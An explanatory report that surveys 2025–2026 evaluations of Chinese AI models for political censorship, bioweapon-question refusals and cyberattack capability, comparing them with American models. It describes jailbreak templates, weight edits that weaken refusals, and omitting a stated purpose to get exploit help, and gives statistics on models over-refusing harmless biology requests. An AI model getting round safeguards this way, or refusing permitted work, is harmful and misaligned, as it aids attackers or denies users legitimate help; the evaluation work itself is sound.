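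The case for concern is that a chatbot can influence many people without their noticing. Anyone can read a state newspaper and criticise it, but a chatbot's answers go to one person at a time. If millions of people ask the same model about Taiwan and it leaves out the same facts each time, few of them will notice. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies documenting how persuasive language models can be. Omissions can also damage ordinary work. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's chief executive, told Albergotti that financial firms worry about how a Chinese model would describe risk in China's property sector.

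Hartford disagrees that any of this is a security problem. He argued that a model trained on Chinese data and subject to Chinese law will reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this is not a vulnerability. He is right that a slanted answer gives an attacker no access to anyone's computer. It also causes no direct physical harm, whereas a model that helped someone make a pathogen could contribute to many deaths. A reader can check a claim about Taiwan against another source, and someone who uses the model only to write software may never ask a political question.

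Several independent groups, using different questions and graders, have found that Chinese models censor answers about China, so the behaviour is well established. It is a serious defect for a newsroom, university or bank that studies China, and benchmarks of mathematics or coding would not reveal it. There is much less evidence that the models influence whole populations, because the tests measured what the models wrote and not whether readers changed their minds. CAISI's rates for V3.1 and Kimi in English were also low. Kimi's adoption was low too. According to NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking had been downloaded only a tenth as often a month after release as R1 had at the same age.

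People who disagree about whether censorship and Party narratives are a safety risk often agree on the facts. They disagree about whether "safety" should cover slow damage to public knowledge or only injuries, attacks and accidents. A government that already treats foreign propaganda as a security threat will naturally extend that concern to chatbots. An evaluator with a small budget who ranks risks by how many people they could kill would test for biological and cyberattack risks first.

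### How Western developers test for political bias

Hartford also complained that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. The complaint is fair, because Western models are not neutral either. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how favourably each model portrayed them. The portrayals differed between models from China, Russia, the Arab countries and the West, but American models also differed significantly from one another, especially on progressive values.

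OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in their own models in late 2025. Both tests deal mainly with partisan divisions in American politics. Anthropic gives the model matched requests from opposing sides, such as to argue for a Republican health policy and for a Democratic one, and checks whether it helps equally with both. OpenAI asks about political topics in wording that ranges from liberal to conservative. It checks whether the model offers its own political opinions, covers only one side or declines without good reason. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94% for even-handedness, according to Fortune (2026).

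That 94% can't be compared with Kimi's 7% or 26%, because Anthropic's score rises when a model treats two sides alike, while CAISI's rises when a model agrees with one government's claims, whatever it writes about the other side. A model could be fair to Republicans and Democrats and still repeat a misleading claim about foreign policy that both parties accept. A Chinese model might also do well on Anthropic's test, since Chinese law gives its developer little reason to favour either American party. To answer Hartford's complaint, an evaluator would have to list the American government's disputed talking points and count how often American and Chinese models agreed with them.

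A test of balance between American parties would also miss Chinese propaganda in Western models. Waight and colleagues found that governments that control their media already influence language models in many countries, because state media end up in the training data. Fortune notes that this does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. But state media in the training data could be one reason the American models in CAISI's 2025 test agreed with 2% to 3% of the misleading narratives.

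## Bioweapons questions: what developers said and what was later measured

The concern about biological weapons is that a model will give people information it should withhold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised this concern about DeepSeek roughly two weeks after R1's release. Anthropic gave Congress some figures seven months later.

### Amodei's claim and his caveat

Schneider (2025) released the interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, on his podcast, ChinaTalk, on 5 February. Near the end, he asked whether Amodei had anything to say to DeepSeek. According to ChinaTalk's transcript, Amodei replied that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever"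 against producing such information.

Amodei added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but that they might become so later in 2025 or in 2026. He advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously.

Amodei described a test of whether a model knows information that is hard to find elsewhere, but the result he gave was about whether DeepSeek's model refused to answer. A model that never refuses could still get most of the questions wrong, and Amodei did not say how many of DeepSeek's answers were right.

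He also gave no questions, sample size or scores, and did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested or which other models had done better. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, because publishing them would show an attacker which information matters, but that reason doesn't apply to the model's name or the number of refusals.

Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek. In the same interview he argued for wider controls on AI chip exports to China, and evidence that a leading Chinese developer was careless would help that case. His caveat is more credible because it weakened his own point.

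Chinese commentators noticed the conflict of interest. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* translated several of their responses. One WeChat account agreed that AI safety mattered but warned of people using it as a shield for "technological hegemony". Another accused Amodei of double standards. These were bloggers and social media users who did not speak for DeepSeek. They attacked Amodei's motives but did not dispute the test result, which they could not check.

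### Anthropic's later figures

In September 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, answered written questions from the House Select Committee on the CCP. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) reports a test of R1-0528, the revision DeepSeek released after Amodei's interview. Anthropic gave the model 24 expert-level bioweapons questions that specialists had rated "concerning". R1-0528 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

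R1-0528 therefore had a few blocks. The Claude models answered about half of the same 24 questions, although the committee had stated in one of its questions to Clark that American models such as Claude "consistently refuse" dangerous biological requests.

The sample is small, but the gap is probably real. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce gaps this large only about 1% to 3% of the time.

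Clark also reported that R1-0528 did about as well as the original R1 on Anthropic's biodefence tests, and that Anthropic had found neither model had capabilities that would create a materially new national security risk. He still argued that a model like R1-0528 could make an attacker's work easier by giving help that a better-protected model would refuse. Both claims could be true if the model's answers saved an attacker time but contained nothing the attacker couldn't have found without it.

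### DeepSeek's own safety tests

Clark complained that DeepSeek had not disclosed what testing, if any, it did before releasing a model. Later that month, Nature published *DeepSeek-R1*, whose safety report is broad but contains no test of whether R1 could help someone make a biological weapon.

The paper gives R1's scores on six public safety benchmarks, which cover subjects such as self-harm, fraud, discrimination and violence. DeepSeek ran two of them and took the other four scores from HELM, an independent testing platform. R1 averaged 95.0% with the company's filter on and 85.9% with it off, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 94.6%. R1 did worst on HarmBench, the benchmark Cisco had used, scoring 35.0% without the filter. The paper attributes this mainly to copyright questions, because R1 wrote out song lyrics when asked.

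DeepSeek's in-house set of 1,120 questions, in Chinese and English, covers 28 subjects ranging from family ethics to terrorism. The group closest to weapons is illegal and criminal behaviour. Without the filter, 28.9% of R1's answers in this group were unsafe, the highest rate of the six models compared and about twice Claude's 14.1%. With the filter on, R1's rate fell to 6.6%. The paper's comment that R1 does "exceptionally well" in this group is therefore true of DeepSeek's own service, which uses the filter, but not of the downloadable weights.

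The filter made an even larger difference against jailbreaks. When DeepSeek combined its questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, the share of unsafe answers from the bare model rose from 25.2% to 85.9%. With the filter on, it was 4.3%, mostly because the service rejected 87.3% of the requests. DeepSeek's own data support Cisco's and CAISI's findings that R1's weights were easy to jailbreak.

The company also translated the questions into 50 languages. A safe answer earned full marks and a refusal earned most of them. R1 on its own scored 74.2%, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%.

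All of these tests check whether R1 says something it shouldn't. The paper's closest test of biology knowledge is GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. R1 scored 71.5% and OpenAI's o1 scored 75.7%. Those questions cover ordinary science. DeepSeek's results therefore neither confirm nor refute what Amodei said about bioweapons.

### Refusal, capability and uplift

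Refusal is whether a model declines to answer a dangerous question. Capability is whether it can give a correct answer that is hard to find elsewhere. Uplift is how much more often people succeed at a harmful task with the model than without it.

A low refusal rate does not by itself make a model dangerous. If an evaluator asked two models the same 100 dangerous questions, one might answer all of them but be weak in biology, while the other might refuse most of them but be strong in it.

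| | Permissive model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 0 | 80 |
| Questions answered | 100 | 20 |
| Share of answers that are correct and hard to find | 3% | 50% |
| Useful answers for an attacker | 3 | 10 |
| Useful answers if the model never refused | 3 | 50 |

A model that refuses a share *r* of *N* questions, and gives useful information in a share *q* of its answers, gives an attacker *N*(1 − *r*)*q* useful answers. A refusal test measures only *r*, so the permissive model looks far worse on it, even though an attacker would learn more from the cautious one. The last row matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. That row assumes the cautious model would be right as often on the questions it refused as on those it answered.

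Even 50 correct answers might not help anyone make a bioweapon, because growing or handling an organism takes equipment and practical skill, and a beginner may not notice when a step has gone wrong. To measure uplift, or how much a model helps, researchers have to give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

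*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this kind, in which beginners attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology. Those who had language models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better overall than those without them. However, many people in both groups failed to finish the whole procedure, so the trial could have missed a real effect, and the models seemed to help with some individual steps. Trials like this are slow and expensive, which is why most evidence on Chinese models concerns refusal or capability.

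Marshall and colleagues also summarise a November 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND tested leading models on biology and chemistry and found that they had substantial expertise, which people could use for harm as well as for research. This finding doesn't show whether the models would share that expertise with a malicious user, or whether the user could do anything with it.

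### OpenAI's comparison with Chinese open models

OpenAI published a capability comparison in August 2025, when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Before the release, it wanted to know whether publishing the weights would give attackers biological help that they couldn't already get from another open model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a private version of gpt-oss that did not refuse requests and was as capable in biology as they could make it. They compared this worst-case model with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

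The worst-case model did about as well as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers have but rarely write down. It was slightly better than R1-0528 at spotting problems in laboratory protocols. On long written answers about biological threats, any difference between it and the three Chinese models was too small to distinguish from chance. Both it and the ordinary gpt-oss clearly beat them on a new test of troubleshooting experiments. The models fell far short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

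SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from new technology, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On average, the worst-case model scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 and three to five percentage points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for treating a model as a serious biological risk.

The questions requiring long written answers also show how refusals can distort a capability score. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero on them because it refused to answer. Other models refused some of them, so Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers.

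The main weakness of the comparison is that Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to their own model. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst the Chinese models could do. A determined group that trained Kimi K2 in the same way might get more from it than these scores suggest. If so, gpt-oss added less to what attackers already had than the study suggests.

OpenAI also had an interest in the result. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that on most of the biology tests some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, which helped to justify the release. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if its open rivals looked capable, while Anthropic stood to gain if DeepSeek looked careless. Their findings are still compatible. By mid-2025 the best Chinese open models had roughly as much knowledge of this biology as the best American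 open model, and Anthropic did not think that DeepSeek's models created a new danger.

### BioTIER's refusal rates

A year later SecureBio measured refusals on a much larger scale. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 requests, and each request had to pass three rounds of expert review. They sorted the requests into three sets.

- 249 concern the rare information that could contribute to a catastrophe, which they think models should withhold from almost everyone.
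- 149 concern research with notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse these for the general public but could answer them for verified scientists.
- 144 are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects. Models should always answer these.

The team sent every request ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. They used no jailbreaks. Three AI graders voted on whether each response contained the information requested. A response that gave the information with a warning counted as an answer. Vague replies about the general subject counted as refusals, as did responses blocked by the provider's filter.

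The table shows how often some of the models refused the 398 requests in the two riskier sets.

| Model | Developer | Open weights | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic, United States | No | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, United States | No | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI, United States | Yes | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Yes | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic, United States | No | 28.1% |
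| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | Yes | 5.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked last of all 52 models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 also refused fewer than 30% of the requests. These results support what Amodei said about refusals, at least for the DeepSeek models released after R1.

Refusal rates differed more consistently between open-weight and closed models than between Chinese and Western ones. No open-weight model refused even half of the requests, and most of the models with high refusal rates were recent, closed American ones. But some Western models rarely refused. Three models from the French company Mistral refused only 9% to 10% of requests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about as few. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused more often than Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025.

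V4 Pro's low refusal rate on BioTIER seems at odds with FAR.AI's finding that it blocked every direct harmful request. The difference is probably due to wording. Some BioTIER requests are explicit, but others embed the dangerous part in an ordinary research problem, where a model that has learned to recognise openly malicious language may miss it. FAR.AI also tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service, where any filter would have added to the refusals.

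The models that refused dangerous requests most often also refused harmless ones most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless set, whereas most models answered more than 98%. The harmless requests it refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects. A Chinese commentator on Amodei's interview had said that many people were already annoyed by how much Claude blocked, and judging by these figures, biologists could have the same complaint. A permissive model is more useful to both virology students and attackers because it answers more of their questions.

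Refusal rates can also change quickly. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four closed models in July 2026, weeks after first testing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and nearly all its refusals now came from Google's filter, which had produced none before. GPT-5.5's rate had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. A ranking of hosted models may therefore soon be out of date. Downloaded weights don't change this way, so a company that runs GLM-5.2 itself should keep getting similar results unless it modifies the model or adds a filter.

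SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strict safeguards on the best closed models give little practical security if people can download a permissive model that is nearly as capable. The refusal data support this as far as access goes. An attacker who used only DeepSeek-V3.1 would have got answers to 379 of the 398 riskier requests, and using other models as well would have added only nine.

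How far the argument holds depends on the quality of those answers, which BioTIER does not measure. Marshall and colleagues say their results put an upper limit on how much information a model gives away and do not measure uplift. DeepSeek-V3.1's 379 answers might all have been accurate and detailed, or many might have misled an attacker. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open ones. If that is right, strict safeguards still delay an attacker's access to the best help, though only by a few months.

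The benchmark has other limits. It uses only single requests in English, without jailbreaks, and developers who have access to it could train their models to do well on it. *BioTIER* also says that several AI companies helped pay for its development, though they had no say in the questions or the analysis. At least one developer has since run the benchmark on its own model, Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the results and cautions that a high refusal rate does not show how much the refusals hinder people with legitimate questions.

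### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

In July 2026, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions from its own private benchmark. It found that GLM-5.2 answered them less often than the other Chinese models it tested but much more often than the American ones, both with and without a public jailbreak. GLM-5.2's answers also contained more of the requested details than the American models' answers did, although jailbreaks often reduced that detail.

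CAISI says the benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". As in its cyberattack test, CAISI graded the answers for full compliance and for relevant keywords. An answer that used the right terms but got the procedure wrong could score highly on both. The result is therefore good evidence of what GLM-5.2 will discuss, but weak evidence of how much it would help an attacker. CAISI did not publish the questions or say how many there were.

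CAISI again left the American models' filters on and ran GLM-5.2 without one. The filters probably mattered more here than in the hijacking tests, because developers build classifiers for biology. On BioTIER, a filter raised Gemini's refusal rate by 28 points.

Comparing open-weight models with each other comes closer to showing what each developer trained its model to do. In BioTIER's results, GLM-5.2's refusal rate was about 14 percentage points below gpt-oss-120B's but 63 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Z.ai may well have put less work into biological refusals than OpenAI did, but much of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the most cautious American models probably comes from safeguards that an open-weight release cannot include.

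GLM-5.2 is also better at science than R1, the model Amodei was discussing. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the 90.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, while DeepSeek had reported 71.5% for R1. CAISI and DeepSeek may have set up the test differently, but a 20-point gap is too large to dismiss. Low refusal rates matter more when a model can answer harder science questions, so R1's harmlessness in early 2025 is little reassurance about GLM-5.2.

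CAISI's report includes capability tests for cyberattack but none for biological weapons. General science questions are a poor substitute for a test of dangerous knowledge. CAISI could run the kind of biology tests OpenAI used on gpt-oss, with refusals reduced as far as possible, and have specialists check GLM-5.2's answers for accuracy.

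## Cyber and autonomy: tests of what the models can do

CAISI has tested the hacking ability of Chinese models since 2025. At first it presented the scores mainly as a comparison between American and Chinese developers. By mid-2026 CAISI and UK AISI were also measuring how close the Chinese models were to being able to carry out an attack on their own.

### Cyber scores in 2025

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek used two cyber benchmarks. Cybench takes its problems from capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text called the flag. In CVE-Bench, a model must exploit publicly known flaws in real web applications. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, using the figures NIST listed in December 2025 when it added Kimi K2 Thinking. The table also includes SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model must fix reported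 problems in real software projects.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 25.4% |

Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* quotes CAISI's summary that the best American model solved 20% to 80% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. These percentages are relative, so they are larger than the percentage-point gaps in the table. GPT-5 solved 84% more Cybench tasks than V3.1, a lead of 33.5 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, a lead of 12 points.

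The American lead in hacking came from closed models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss did better than Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench but worse on CVE-Bench, so there was no clear American advantage among open models.

NIST described Kimi as only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, and "modest" is a fair description of the average gain, but Kimi scored almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench, the largest gain on any of the eight benchmarks in NIST's comparison.

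CAISI also compared prices in 2025 and found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, for similar performance. Cybernews pointed out that V3.1 is huge and GPT-5-mini is relatively small. CAISI compared them because they performed at about the same level. That is the right basis for a buyer, who pays for results regardless of the model's size.

CAISI made a similar comparison in 2026, and NIST reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because every other American model it considered either performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. The result favoured DeepSeek, so it is hard to argue that CAISI always picks its comparison model to flatter American companies.

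### How CAISI combines the scores

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing for estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

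p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The odds that a model solves a task, p/(1 − p), equal e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ, where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI then rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds.

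V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. On a hard task that V4 Pro solves only 5% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 43% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so if the errors are independent, the true ratio of their odds is probably between 11 and 18.

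The ratio is smaller on whole benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and V4 Pro scored 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were about four times as high. A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and both models will solve the easiest and fail the hardest, which brings their average scores closer together.

A single ability score also does not show differences between fields. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, although its overall score was 199 points lower. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate statistical model to the cyber benchmarks, which gives a better idea of how the models compare at hacking.

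### The disagreement over V4 Pro

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two estimates come from different benchmarks. On science and mathematics, V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6 in CAISI's tests too. It fell well behind on three others:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
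|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves difficult hacking challenges | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewrites a program in another language | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solves abstract puzzles | 63% | No result | 46% |

The last two use private tasks, so Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks applies to them too. But a model trained on public tasks, whether or not its developer intended this, can score well by reproducing memorized answers.

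CAISI's data cast some doubt on the idea that V4 Pro did well on public tests because it had seen them before. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, dropped by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, so the simplest explanation is that PortBench is harder. Both models may also have seen some of the SWE-Bench problems in training, which this comparison would not reveal.

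NIST states that CAISI "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and did not choose benchmarks by their results. This answers the charge that CAISI sought out tests on which V4 Pro would do badly. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and NIST doesn't say that it committed to them in advance. But CAISI's commitment doesn't show that its suite is well balanced. CAISI gives each of its five fields equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, was V4 Pro's only test of abstract reasoning, so it counted as much toward the overall score as all three mathematics benchmarks together.

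The hacking score is also less reliable than it looks, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the statistical model to estimate the full result. Given CAISI's choice of fields, the eight-month figure is a reasonable estimate of V4 Pro's overall position, but it is weak evidence about the model's ability to hack.

### GLM-5.2 and the step to exploits

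In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released four months before it. CAISI's report did not cover abstract reasoning, so the six-month overall gap cannot be compared with V4 Pro's eight-month gap to measure Chinese progress.

The new cyber benchmark was ExploitBench. An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not intend. For each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, CAISI gave the model a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixed the flaw. The model then had up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it could.

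ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags per flaw. A model earns the first flags by reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. Later flags require it to read and change memory at will, then to control the order in which the program runs its instructions. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. CAISI reports the share of all flags that each model captured.

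| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

The American models ran without their filters but were still trained to refuse some requests. If they refused some of the tasks, the true gap in ability would be wider than the table shows.

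GLM-5.2's own refusals did not affect the results. In a separate check of ten ExploitBench tasks, CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused, though it had turned down most requests that stated a malicious purpose. An attacker can usually leave the purpose out, and exploit development looks the same whether a criminal or a security researcher asks for it.

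### Kimi K3 in a simulated company network

Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3. According to NIST, Kimi K3 captured 32% of the flags on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report. The stated error is too small to explain the difference, so the set-up had probably changed, and scores from the two reports should not be mixed.

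Kimi K3's 32% came entirely from the earlier stages. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. This matters more to a defender than the percentages do, because running code can let an attacker install spyware, whereas crashing a browser is only a nuisance.

The second test measured whether the model could keep an attack going without human help. It used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. Experts estimate that a person would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to find each step itself. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

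Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best American models did so in six or seven. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 0.3% and 45%. Even a low rate could be useful to an attacker who can try again.

A real company might notice the model's failed attempts, but the simulated network has no defenders or security software, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The designers also made sure the attack could be completed. NIST therefore limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" and assumed that someone had already given the model access and told it to attack. Many small businesses have systems like these, so even this limited conclusion is concerning.

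No refusal by Kimi K3 stopped the tests. The institutes could run only some of their cyber evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the other models' scores.

The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 may have been weaker at exploits than at general tasks because it learned from an Anthropic model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so those outputs would have included few good examples of exploit development. The results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had done less training on exploits than the American companies had, because the test measured only the finished model and not where its training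 data came from.

### Estimates of the gap in months

UK AISI also measured the gap in its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as cryptography problems and finding flaws in websites. They range from problems a technically minded beginner could solve to eight that normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading models of four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

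On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which was not at the frontier even then. The Chinese models were therefore further behind in long attacks than in short exercises. UK AISI could not tell whether they lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It gave these results less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

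V4 Pro's estimated lag varied with the test. It was eight months on CAISI's overall measure, five on UK AISI's short tasks and more than seven on the simulated network.

The open models were also much cheaper. One full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help only if V4 Pro's failures were partly due to chance, not if it stalled at the same obstacle every time.

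UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its tools to get their best performance. It also warned against projecting the narrower gap forward. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and the July comparison could not show how soon an open model would match them.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did so on at least one test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned on 14 August that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai had published no cyber benchmark results for GLM-5.2.

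CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on 17 September. The assessment found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

On 29 September, Anthropic followed with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders because the model could build complete exploits without human help. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

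The difference between 50 and 56 could easily be due to chance. The 12% and 14% count only complete exploits, while CAISI's percentages count every flag along the way. GLM-5.3's 12% is therefore a much stronger result than Kimi K3's 32%, which included no complete exploits.

Anthropic also ran a private benchmark on which neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 had succeeded at all. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Working with human researchers, it found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit from two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 in API fees.

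These demonstrations show that a skilled attacker could save a great deal of time, but because experts supervised them, they do not show what a beginner could achieve. Anthropic's simple techniques for getting round GLM-5.3's safeguards worked 64% to 100% of the time. Its researchers also altered the model's weights to weaken its refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the report supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, but the report's findings agree with CAISI's on the main point. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, the same four-month gap. By August, Mythos Preview was no longer the strongest American model.

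In November, the House Homeland Security Committee drew on both sets of findings to argue that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The evidence on GLM-5.3 supports this as of the model's release. By November, however, estimates of the overall gap were growing. Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and that tighter controls on chips and on copying American models' outputs might widen the gap to nine months.

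Whether the gap is four months or nine matters a great deal for competition between the two countries but less for danger, because a model that can build a complete exploit can still do so after better ones appear. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws with the newest closed models, but companies that have not installed the fixes stay exposed. DeepSeek's models were well behind the frontier in every cyber test described here, but the committee cited public reports that a hacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 had used a Chinese security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. The reports do not establish how much the model contributed, or whether the hacker could have succeeded without it.

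### Acting alone and following instructions

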